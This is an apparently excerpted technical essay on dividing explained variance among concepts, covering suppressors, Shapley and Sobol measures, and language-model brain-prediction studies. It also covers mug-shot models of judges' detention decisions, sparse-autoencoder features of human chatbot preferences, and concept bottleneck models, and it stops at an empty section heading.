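In the last row, concept 2 has no correlation with the target, yet adding it raises R² from 0.25 to 0.391. Suppose the target is an essay's grade, concept 1 is the number of rare words, and concept 2 is how technical the topic is, and that technical essays contain more rare words but get the same grades on average. The number of rare words then reflects both the student's vocabulary, which matters for the grade, and the topic, which doesn't. Subtracting 0.6 times the topic score from concept 1 removes the variation due to topic. The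 remainder has a standard deviation of 0.8, so its correlation with the grade is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which gives an R² of 0.391. Statisticians call concept 2 a *suppressor* because it suppresses irrelevant variation in another predictor.

The shared part in this row is 0.25 + 0 − 0.391 = −0.141. It can be negative because it is a difference between R² values, not a variance. This happens whenever two concepts predict more together than the sum of what they predict alone. Diagrams of overlapping circles can't show a negative shared part, since an area can't be negative. Setting the shared part to zero would make the parts add up to 0.531 instead of 0.391.

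Redundancy and suppression can also cancel out. In the third row, the shared part is exactly zero even though the concepts correlate at 0.6. So a shared part of zero doesn't show that two concepts are uncorrelated, and concepts with a small positive shared part may overlap a good deal.

The rules differ most for the suppressor. Its unique part is 0.141, its Shapley value is half of that, and its Pratt value is zero because its correlation with the target is zero. In the third row, the Pratt value is negative, although adding concept 2 improves the prediction. The unique part is the right figure for deciding whether to keep a concept, and a Pratt value near zero is not a reason to drop one.

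### Crediting the accuracy of a fixed model

Unique parts and Shapley values come from fitting new regressions to subsets of the concepts. Someone who already uses a model may instead want to know how much each concept contributes to its accuracy on new cases, with the weights left as they are. Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, derives an exact answer for any prediction ŷ that is a sum of components ŷⱼ, such as weight times score. With everything centred on its mean, the reduction in squared error relative to guessing the mean is

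$$\mathrm{Var}(y) - \mathrm{Var}(y-\hat y) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\hat y) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat y)$$

Since ŷ is the sum of its components, both terms on the right split into one piece per component:

$$C_j = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,\hat y_j) - \mathrm{Cov}(\hat y,\hat y_j)$$

Hentschel obtains this from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions and extends it to log loss by averaging along a path from the baseline prediction to the final one. In a least-squares fit, the errors on the cases used for fitting are uncorrelated with every component, so Cⱼ divided by the variance of y equals the Pratt measure. The two differ on new cases.

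The model in the first row of the table gives both concepts a weight of 0.3125. If the school then changes its marking scheme so that concept 2 no longer correlates with the grade, and everything else stays the same, the old model's R² on the new essays is exactly zero. The contributions are C₁ = 0.156 and C₂ = −0.156, which cancel. Pratt values computed on the new essays would be 0.156 and 0, so they don't show that concept 2 makes the predictions worse. Removing concept 2 and keeping the old weight on concept 1 would raise R² by 0.215, so the size of the negative contribution doesn't predict the effect of removing the concept.

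In Hentschel's simulations, with five correlated features and 500 new cases, the choice of measure mattered most for weak models. The largest gap between a feature's shares under the two measures had a median of 1.5 percentage points when the true R² was 0.60, and 59 points when it was 0.02. Negative contributions also became larger as the features became more correlated. They averaged 20% of the total improvement when the true R² was 0.30 and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9.

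Hentschel shows that Cⱼ is also a Shapley value, but unlike LMG, it averages over subsets of the fixed components without refitting the weights. For the suppressor in the last row of the table, Cⱼ is 0 and LMG is 0.070, so researchers who report "Shapley values" need to specify which kind they used.

### Interactions and Sobol indices

Flexible models don't have to add up separate effects. Functional ANOVA writes the output of any model with two inputs as

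$$f(x_1,x_2) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$$

Here f₀ is the average output, f₁ is how far the average output for a given x₁ lies from f₀, and f₂ is the same for x₂. The interaction f₁₂ is whatever remains. If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances V₁, V₂ and V₁₂ add up to the variance of f. Sobol indices express them as fractions:

$$S_1 = \frac{V_1}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_1 = \frac{V_1+V_{12}}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(f|x_2)]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

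S₁ is the *first-order* index and T₁ the *total* index, which includes every interaction that involves x₁.

A model might add four points to an essay's grade if it has both a clear thesis and good evidence, and nothing otherwise. Suppose half of the essays have a clear thesis, half have good evidence, and the two are independent. The bonus then has a variance of 3. Essays with a clear thesis get two points more on average than those without, which accounts for a variance of 1. Evidence also accounts for 1, and the interaction between the two accounts for the remaining 1. Each concept therefore has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. The total indices sum to 4/3 because both include the interaction, whereas the Shapley rule divides it equally and gives each concept 1/2. A linear regression on the two concepts without an interaction term would explain only two-thirds of the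 variance in the bonus and leave the other third in the residual, even though no concept is missing from the list.

Now suppose the two qualities have a correlation of 0.6, so that 40% of essays have both, 40% have neither and 20% have just one. The first-order indices rise to 2/3 each, and the total indices fall to 1/3 each. The first-order indices now sum to more than 1, and each total index is smaller than its first-order index, neither of which can happen with independent inputs. These values are correct and arise because the terms f₁ and f₂ now vary together, and their covariance cannot be assigned to either one alone.

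The indices are still meaningful as R² values. S₁ is the best R² that any formula could reach with concept 1 alone, and T₁ is concept 1's unique part. The shared part is then S₁ + S₂ − 1, which is −1/3 for independent qualities and +1/3 when they correlate 0.6. Interaction lowers the shared part and overlap raises it, and the two effects cancel at a correlation of 1/3. The Shapley values are 1/2 in all of these cases, so they add up to 1 but don't distinguish overlap from interaction. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) gives a decomposition that separately reports what each feature contributes alone, through interactions and through its dependence on other features.

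### Predicting brain recordings from language models

Neuroscientists routinely divide explained variance this way and call it *variance partitioning*. In a typical study, people read or listen to text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity. The researchers run the same text through a language model and use ridge regression to predict the recordings from the model's activations.

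An influential 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models and three sets of recordings. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, did best, and on one set it accounted for 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Models that were better at next-word prediction also predicted the brain better. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, and Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same recordings to find out how much simpler features could explain:

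- *Pereira*: fMRI scans (which track blood oxygen) of 10 people reading short passages, with one response for each of 627 sentences.
- *Fedorenko*: electrodes on the brains of 5 people reading 52 sentences of eight words each.
- *Blank*: fMRI scans of 5 people listening to eight stories.

Their main measure is the percentage of the language model's explained variance that a set of simple features M also explains:

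$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{M+LLM} - R^2_M}{R^2_{LLM}}$$

The numerator is the language model's unique part, so Ω is the shared part divided by the language model's R². In the essay example with two interchangeable concepts, Ω would be 0.1875/0.25 = 75%. On held-out data, extra features can lower R² through overfitting, which would make the language model's unique part look too small. The 2026 paper therefore replaces the joint R² with the language model's R² whenever the language model alone scores higher.

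The first problem was that Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could land in both. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring responses are similar regardless of the text. Hadidi and colleagues built features that contain no language and record only which moments are close together in the same passage, sentence or story. With random splits, GPT2-XL did not predict significantly better than these features on any of the three datasets, and the features accounted for over 80% of its explained variance on Pereira, over 50% on Fedorenko and nearly 100% on Blank. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, the features by construction predicted nothing. GPT2-XL's scores also fell, and among models that use context, scores no longer correlated significantly with next-word prediction.

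For the passages, Feghhi and colleagues then added simple features step by step, with whole passages held out:

| Features | Ω, experiment 1 | Ω, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + a fixed code for each word | 81% | 90% |
| + codes for word senses | 86% | 93% |
| + codes for sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Only length and position are named concepts in the ordinary sense. The word codes are lists of 1,024 numbers without names, so the 81% and 90% show that a simpler predictor would do, but not that people can describe what it predicts from. The average R² values in the same study also allow a full split between GPT2-XL and the simple features, here length, position and word codes:

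| Part of explained variance | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only GPT2-XL | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Only the simple features | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Either | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Joint R² | 0.036 | 0.053 |

In both experiments, well over half of the explained variance is shared, and in the second the simple features uniquely explain more of the variance than the other features do. The joint R² is only 4–5% in these noisy recordings.

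The 2026 paper found similar results with position, word rate (the number of words per sentence or scan) and GloVe, a standard set of word vectors. Together these accounted for over 85% of GPT2-XL's explained variance on Pereira. GloVe added nothing on the other two datasets, where position and word rate accounted for over 80% on Fedorenko and nearly 100% on Blank. The Blank figure means little because Ω divides by the variance GPT2-XL explained, which was almost zero there. For an untrained GPT2-XL, with random weights, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% on every dataset. This undercuts an earlier suggestion that the architecture alone makes such models brain-like.

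It would be a mistake to credit position and word rate with all the variance they share with the trained model. In the Fedorenko recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence, so a position score also tracks that process. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the variance that position predicts may reflect language content, position itself or both. Their result means that the shared variance is no longer evidence that GPT2-XL resembles the brain, but the result can't show that the resemblance is absent.

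*Open reviews* (2025) includes a detailed reply to a 2025 preprint of the paper. The reviewer agreed that random splits had undermined core results, but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. Most of the studies the reviewer checked had held out continuous stretches of data, and many had included word rate as a control since 2016. The reviewer also objected that the three datasets are small and unusual. The reviewer added that larger studies had found the correlation with next-word prediction, including one with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets and reports that only one of the 28 studies it reviewed on other datasets had used random splits.

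Some work with other controls finds that a unique part remains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (Merlin and Toneva, 2025) reports that language models still predicted activity in language regions after controls for word-level information and next-word accuracy. The result depends heavily on the controls, though. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used three datasets of people following films, podcasts and stories, and compared language models with controls such as random features of the same size and activations shifted in time. Of 414 combinations of dataset, model, layer and score, 196 improved on a baseline of simple features, but none beat both the baseline and the best control. A month later, *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) reported that 67 of 432 combinations from two of these datasets passed a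 similar test. Both tests are strict, because the best of many controls will score well partly by luck. Since the two papers share an author and datasets, the change from none to 67 probably reflects differences in the analysis more than facts about the brain.

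## Explaining a trained model's predictions with features people can name

Hadidi and colleagues could check how much of a language model's success came from sentence position and word rate because they already suspected those two features. Often nobody has a good list of suspects. Researchers can then use the trained model to look for features that the list is missing, in five steps:

1. Train a flexible model to predict the outcome, and set some cases aside.
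2. Have people or a language model score those cases on named features that earlier research suggests.
3. Regress the model's predictions on the scores. The R² is the share of the variance in the predictions that the features describe.
4. Regress the actual outcome on the scores and the prediction together. If the prediction still improves the forecast, it contains information about the outcome that the scores don't.
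5. Look for a new feature that varies with the prediction, and have new raters score it. Then search again among cases that are alike in that feature.

Step 4 is necessary because a low R² in step 3 could mean that the list lacks an important feature, or only that the model's predictions contain many errors unrelated to the outcome.

### Predicting which defendants a judge will jail

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, applied the procedure to pretrial hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. The researchers collected records and mug shots for 81,166 arrests between 2017 and 2020. After dropping unusable cases, they trained their models on 22,696 arrests and tested them on 9,604 others, with no defendant in both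 groups. They left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the article, because trying many models on the same test cases will eventually produce one that fits them by luck. The main findings held up on those cases.

Judges jailed 23.3% of the defendants in the test set. One model predicted these decisions from the charge, prior record, age and gender, and a neural network predicted them from the pixels of the mug shot alone. The full model is a weighted average of the two predictions.

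| | AUC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.780 | 0.11 |
| Mug shot only | 0.625 | 0.03 |
| Mug shot's share of the predictable signal | 44.6% | 27.3% |

The AUC share is (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.780 − 0.5), or about 45%, since random guessing scores 0.5. The R² share is 0.03/0.11, or about 27%. As with the essays that passed or failed, the share is larger on the AUC scale. The R² share is also sensitive to rounding, since using the mug-shot model's R² of 0.0331 from the study's regressions would raise it to about 30%.

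A mug shot shows a defendant's gender and approximate age, which are also inputs to the other model, so the two models overlap and neither share measures what the face adds to the rest of the file. The total is also uncertain, because the full model leaves 89% of the variance in decisions unpredicted, and some of that could be predictable from information that the judge hears but that isn't in the model's input, such as the police account of the arrest.

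Even so, detention rates differ by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest mug-shot predictions and the quarter with the lowest, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. The model predicts what judges do, so these results don't establish whether a face reveals anything about a defendant's future conduct.

### What the known features describe

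Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the network had only picked up on race, gender and other things already known to affect judges. They paid online workers to rate the mug shots for skin tone and for four impressions that psychologists have linked to how people treat one another: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other workers looked at pairs of defendants of the same race, gender and age group, and guessed which one the judge had jailed. Their guesses could reflect any cue people respond to, including cues they can't put into words, and were right 51.4% of the time.

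Together, these features explained 22.3% of the variance in the mug-shot model's predictions. Gender alone explained 19.5%, and age, race, skin tone, the four impressions and the guesses added less than three percentage points.

The next regressions used the judges' actual decisions as the target. The mug-shot model had an R² of 0.0331, the known features without the guesses had 0.0162, and the two together had 0.0370. These figures allow a split into unique and shared parts:

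| Part of the explained variance in decisions | R² |
|---|---|
| Only the mug-shot model | 0.0208 |
| Only the known features | 0.0039 |
| Either | 0.0123 |

The known features can account for 37% of what the mug-shot model explains about the decisions, and the other 63% is new. Ludwig and Mullainathan emphasize instead the weight on the model's prediction, which fell by only 11% (from 0.696 to 0.617) when they added every known feature and the guesses. The R² split makes the overlap look larger, but on both measures much of the information in the network's predictions is not in the known features.

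### Morphing faces to find a new feature

Finding the missing feature is harder than showing that there is one. A common tool, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that most affect a prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a model that predicts age, and it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a map that highlighted only the eyes would not show how they would have to change to alter the prediction.

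They instead made pairs of synthetic faces that differed in predicted detention and as little as possible in anything else. Changing pixels directly soon produces images that don't look like faces, so they first trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real mug shots. This gave them a space of realistic faces. Starting from a random face, they moved through this space in the direction that changed predicted detention the most. In one example, the prediction ranges from 13% at one end of the resulting sequence of faces to 41% at the other.

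They tested the method on age, where they knew the answer. People who compared morphed pairs picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people each looked at 50 pairs morphed towards higher or lower predicted detention, guessed which face had the higher prediction, and learned the right answer after each guess. Their accuracy began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person looked.

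To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan held grooming fixed. They trained a new detention model on pairs of real defendants, one jailed and one released, who had the same grooming score and similar skin tone, so grooming could not help the model tell them apart. They did not try to block changes in grooming during the morphing because they had no ratings of the synthetic faces, and a model's estimates would have contained errors that built up over hundreds of small steps. Another 52 people looked at morphs based on the new model, and about 22% of their comments described a wider, fuller or heavier face, a feature the researchers called "heavy-faced". Judges jailed well-groomed defendants less often than others, and they also jailed heavy-faced defendants less often.

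Researchers who inspect morphed faces might see their own ideas in them, as people do with inkblots. The researchers call this the Rorschach test problem. To avoid it, they paid strangers to name the features, and three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the comments into categories. The answers also depended little on which pairs of faces a person saw. Among people who had seen mostly different pairs from someone who mentioned grooming, 31% also mentioned it, compared with 35% of everyone.

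Agreement of this kind shows that one researcher didn't simply imagine the difference, but it could still come from a habit that most people share, such as commenting on hair and beards. In a stronger test, a separate group of 343 people rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming. Defendants they rated as better groomed had lower predicted detention. If the first group had imagined the difference, these ratings should have been unrelated to the model's predictions.

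### What the two new features add

Grooming alone explains 2.5% of the variance in the predictions, heaviness 3.8%, and the two together 6.0%. Adding both to the known features raises the R² from 22.3% to 27.3%, a gain almost twice what all the known features other than gender had added. After two rounds, 73% of the variance in the predictions is still unexplained. Ludwig and Mullainathan stopped there because they wanted to demonstrate the procedure, not to explain the judges completely.

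The figure for grooming is probably too low because the ratings were noisy. Two people's ratings of the same mug shot correlated at only 0.14. The test images had about 10.8 ratings each, and averaging that many ratings gives a reliability of about 0.64 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Perfectly reliable ratings would have explained about 3.9% of the variance in the predictions instead of 2.5%.

For the judges' actual decisions, the R² is 0.0061 with the new features and 0.0218 with all the named features together. The study describes the first figure as 28% of the explanatory power of the full list, but that share includes variance the new features share with the old ones. Removing heaviness from the full list lowers the R² to 0.0183, while removing grooming lowers it only to 0.0215, so grooming adds just 0.0003 beyond the other features. Grooming seems to overlap heavily with older features,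 especially attractiveness, which no longer helped to explain the model's predictions once grooming was in the regression. This overlap doesn't show which of the two impressions affects judges, if either does.

Lawyers who work with these judges did not seem to know about the features already. When 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society explained what drives detention decisions, the only aspect of appearance they mentioned was race. Their predictions were about as accurate as the mug-shot model's on the same 360 cases (R² of 0.0165 and 0.0166). Combining the two gave an R² of 0.0338, so there was almost no overlap in the variance they explained.

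All of these results are correlations. Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment in which online participants acted as judges for defendants with randomly assigned criminal records and faces morphed to look more or less groomed or heavy. Participants recommended jail more often for defendants who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. This is evidence that appearance affected the participants' choices, though only a field experiment could show the same for real judges.

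### Why the percentages do not multiply

Known features explain 22% of the variance in the predictions, and the predictions explain 3% of the variance in decisions. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that known features explain 0.7% of the variance in decisions. The measured figure is 1.6%. The same thing happens with every list of features in the study:

| Features | R² for predictions | R² for decisions | Product of first column and 0.0331 |
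|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, age, race | 0.199 | 0.0101 | 0.0066 |
| + skin tone | 0.204 | 0.0119 | 0.0067 |
| + four impressions | 0.220 | 0.0162 | 0.0073 |
| Grooming and heaviness only | 0.060 | 0.0061 | 0.0020 |
| All of these and the guesses | 0.273 | 0.0218 | 0.0090 |

Write m for the prediction and fit the decision as y = a + bm + e, where e is whatever the prediction misses. If e is uncorrelated with every feature score in C, then

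$$R^2(y|C) = R^2(m|C)\times R^2(y|m)$$

The essay example meets this condition because the ideal model misses only noise. The concepts explain 0.4 of the predictable half of the variance, so the product 0.4 × 0.5 gives the correct share, 0.2. The mug-shot model does not meet the condition. Its predictions are 11.9 percentage points higher for men than for women, and the slope b is 0.696, so if gender mattered only through the prediction, men would be jailed 8.3 points more often. The actual difference is 10.2 points. The variance that gender explains grows with the square of this difference, so gender explains about one and a half times as much of the variance in decisions as the product gives.

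A slope below 1 also means that the predictions vary too much. Part of their variance is error unrelated to judges, and the features describe 22% of the total variance, including this error. If the features mostly describe the informative part of the predictions, the 22% understates how much of that part they describe.

### Finding features of text automatically

Ludwig and Mullainathan needed hundreds of people to name and score two features. For text, software can now do most of this work. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. A sparse autoencoder converts each list into a few features, and the method selects the features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. A language model then uses example texts to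 propose a description of each selected feature, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". On artificial data with known answers, the method recovered those answers better than competing methods did. Movva and colleagues also used it to look for differences between the parties' speeches in the US Congress.

Each description is a hypothesis to test on other texts. A program that produces hundreds of candidates will find some that fit by chance, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs large-scale generation with formal statistical tests. Sparse autoencoders may be best suited to searching for unknown features. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the autoencoders can be valuable for this even if other methods are better at acting on concepts people already have in mind.

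### Human preferences between chatbot answers

Companies train chatbots partly on preference data, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and its scores then guide the chatbot's training. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, asked how much of such a model's success a short list of features could reproduce. They subtracted the embedding of one answer from that of the other and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, of which about four were active for a typical pair. They did this separately for each of seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, and reported the accuracy for five:

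| Dataset | AUC, reward model | AUC, embeddings | AUC, 32 features | Features' share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The share is a version of completeness that uses AUC as the measure and 0.5 as the naive score. On average, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' gain. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier study with a similar method, also found that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets.

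The 67% figure is the average of the five shares. Averaging the AUCs before dividing would give 65%. More importantly, neither figure is a share of variance. If the scores of winning and losing answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, average AUCs of 0.672 and 0.766 would correspond to R² values of about 0.09 and 0.21, and the features' share would be about 43%.

The gap is largest on HH-RLHF, and much of it arises in the embeddings, before any features are described. The embeddings achieve only half of the reward model's gain on this dataset, so no dictionary built from them could be expected to close the gap. One reason for the shortfall is that the method uses the answers but ignores the prompt. When Movva and colleagues let the embeddings of prompts and answers interact, the AUC rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

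A bigger qualification is that the 67% could be well above what the features' descriptions would explain. The regression used the features' activations, which the autoencoder computes, rather than scores from a rater who had read the descriptions. To test the descriptions, a second language model read each one and judged which of two answers fitted it better. Its judgements correlated with the activations at 0.33 on average, and a correlation of that size corresponds to about 11% of the variance. The correlation was statistically significant for about 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset. Some of the disagreement must come from the rater, which could only answer "first", "second" or "neither". Ludwig and Mullainathan used a stricter test, because their raters knew only the feature's name.

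The descriptions have some independent support. In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive ones. Three outside researchers examined 47 predictive features and found all of them clear and 41 helpful.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead prompts a language model to propose principles that would explain people's choices. Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from each method on five datasets. When they entered both lists in the same regression, 34 of their 50 features and 21 of the other method's 50 were statistically significant. Each method therefore found things the other missed. The prompted principles tended to be broad, such as answering the question directly, while the autoencoder's features tended to be more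 specific.

### Length and style

Long answers often win, and many other features, such as headings and lists, tend to come with length. If a regression leaves length out, features that mostly reflect length look like separate preferences, so Movva and colleagues included the difference in word count. Even at equal length, answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often among LMArena users. On Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs instead of bullet points won 48 points less often. Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, likewise found that both human evaluators and widely used reward models favour particular formats.

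These are averages, and people differ. An estimated 18% of the annotators on Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to lists, and no other feature in that dataset divided them as much. Preferences also vary between datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF, so a list of concepts that describes one reward model well may describe another badly.

The share of variance a feature explains depends on how often it distinguishes the two answers, as well as on how much it changes the win rate. On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowers an answer's win rate by 31 points, while formatting makes a difference of 19 points. But refusals distinguish the two answers in only 16% of pairs, and formatting does so in 45%. A 19-point difference moves each answer's chance of winning 9.5 points from one half, so formatting accounts for roughly 0.45 × 0.095² = 0.0041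 of a total variance of 0.25, or 1.6%. The same calculation for refusals gives 1.5%, about the same share despite their larger effect, because they are less common. Both estimates treat each feature on its own.

A named feature can also predict a choice for a reason its name doesn't suggest. On Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. The annotators were mostly politically centrist or left-wing, and the examples suggest that they disliked the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompt. A reward model trained on these choices might still give lower scores to answers that emphasize sustainability when it is relevant.

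To test whether refusals have a causal effect, Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the recorded choices, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, and its other abilities did not change significantly. The pairs selected by the feature therefore affect how the reward model treats unsafe requests, which the AUC shares alone could not have shown.

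### Scientific regret minimization

Morphing and sparse autoencoders both search for features directly. *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) instead starts with a theory and uses a strong model to find the cases where the theory fails. Scientists have long looked for missing ideas in the cases where a theory's error is largest, but when the data are noisy human choices, those cases are often just the ones where somebody did something unusual.

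Suppose a theory predicts that 60% of people will choose option A in each of two problems. It is right about the first problem, but in the second 80% choose A. The expected squared error for a single choice is

$$0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2 = 0.24 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times0.4^2+0.2\times0.6^2=0.20$$

The theory has the larger error on the problem it gets right, because choices there are harder to predict. Suppose a neural network trained on many similar problems predicts 62% for the first problem and 78% for the second. The squared differences between the theory and the network are 0.0004 and 0.0324, so the larger difference is on the second problem, which the theory gets wrong. Ranking problems by the difference between the theory and the network removes the noise in individual choices but adds the network's own errors. The method therefore helps only when the network is closer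 to the true probabilities than the raw choices are, which usually takes a lot of data.

Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to part of the Moral Machine data, a collection of about 40 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. They compared a simple theory of these judgements with a neural network, looked for a pattern in the largest differences, added it to the theory and compared again. Adding principles that depend on how the two groups differ, for example in age or sex, improved the theory. The researchers then ran separate tests on people, which confirmed three of the patterns. Without such tests, a systematic error in the network would end up in the theory.

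Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used the same method with Centaur, a large language model they further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of varying reliability. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated a rule from the data: choose the product with more positive ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule described people's choices better than the theories from the original study did, but not as well as Centaur.

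The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. People had often chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it, even though there was no tie to break. When the researchers replaced the two-step rule with a weighted average of its two parts, it predicted choices as well as Centaur. The original rule already included both considerations, so the variance it left unexplained came from how it combined them.

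## Models with a concept layer and a bypass around it

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained their mug-shot model first, then looked for concepts to describe what it had learned. In a *concept bottleneck model*, the designers choose the concepts before training, and the model can use only those concepts to make its prediction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. One network reads the input, such as a photograph of a bird, and scores every concept on a list ("red breast", "hooked beak"). A second part, often just a weighted sum, predicts the species from those scores alone. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the species, and it penalizes errors in both.

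A user can see which scores led to a prediction and correct them. If the model gets the breast colour wrong, the user enters the right one and the second part makes a new prediction. Researchers call this correction an *intervention*. The concepts account for all the variance in such a model's predictions, provided that each score carries only information about the concept it is named after. When scores carry other information as well, researchers call this leakage. The model loses accuracy whenever the list leaves out something relevant to the prediction.

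### What an incomplete list costs

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, extend the rule that concepts C can't carry more information about an outcome Y than the inputs X do. They add the model's prediction Ŷ to the chain:

$$I(Y;\hat Y) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;X)$$

The step from X to C loses any information the concepts leave out. The step from C to Ŷ loses any information the second part of the model is too simple to use, such as a quadratic effect when that part can only compute a weighted sum of the concept scores.

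Errors in scoring the concepts are another source of loss. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, report results that help to separate these errors from gaps in the list. They used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and AwA2, with 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They trained models with the full list of concepts for each set, and again after deleting most of the list:

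| Accuracy (%) | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network without a concept layer | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Bottleneck, concepts scored by the model | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

With the full lists, the bottleneck costs next to nothing. With the short ones, it costs 17 points on the birds and 24 on the animals. (The image network uses no concepts, yet its accuracy differs by almost four points between the two versions of CUB, so a gap of that size can arise from other details of the set-up.)

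The bottom row suggests that the two losses have different causes. The nine animal concepts give only 76.2% accuracy even when every score is correct, so the list is the main limit. The 22 bird concepts would give 84.9% with correct scores, far better than the image network, so much of the loss on the birds comes from scoring errors. A longer list can partly compensate for these errors because its concepts overlap. In CUB, all photographs of a species also share the same concept labels, whether or not the feature is visible, so the true labels contain information about the species that the picture may not show.

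### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues, in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), proposed a score for how much of a trained network's accuracy a set of concepts preserves. They split the network f at one of its layers. Let v(x) be the concept scores computed from the activations at that layer, and h the rest of the network, which turns activations into a predicted class. A learned function g tries to rebuild the activations from the concept scores:

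$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[\,y = h(g(v(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = f(x)\,\big] - a_r}$$

Here h(·) and f(x) stand for the predicted class, a_r is the accuracy of random guessing, and the supremum is the best result any g could achieve. A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all the network's accuracy, and 0 means they do no better than guessing. In practice researchers train one particular g, so a better g could raise the score.

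This is the same kind of ratio as the completeness of economic theories, with accuracy in place of squared error. Applying it to the table gives (47.9 − 0.5)/(64.8 − 0.5) = 74% for the 22 bird concepts and 73% for the nine animal concepts. With the true concept labels in place of the model's scores, the ratios are 131% and 82%. A share cannot exceed 100%, but the bird ratio does because the true bird labels contain information that the image network does not extract from the photographs. Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by computing their concept scores from the network's own activations.

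Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) use the name "completeness score" for a different measure, based on mutual information, for models that have other variables besides the concepts. Debot and Marra point out in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) that this score can be high even when a model's predictions rely heavily on those other variables.

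### Adding a bypass and measuring how much it matters

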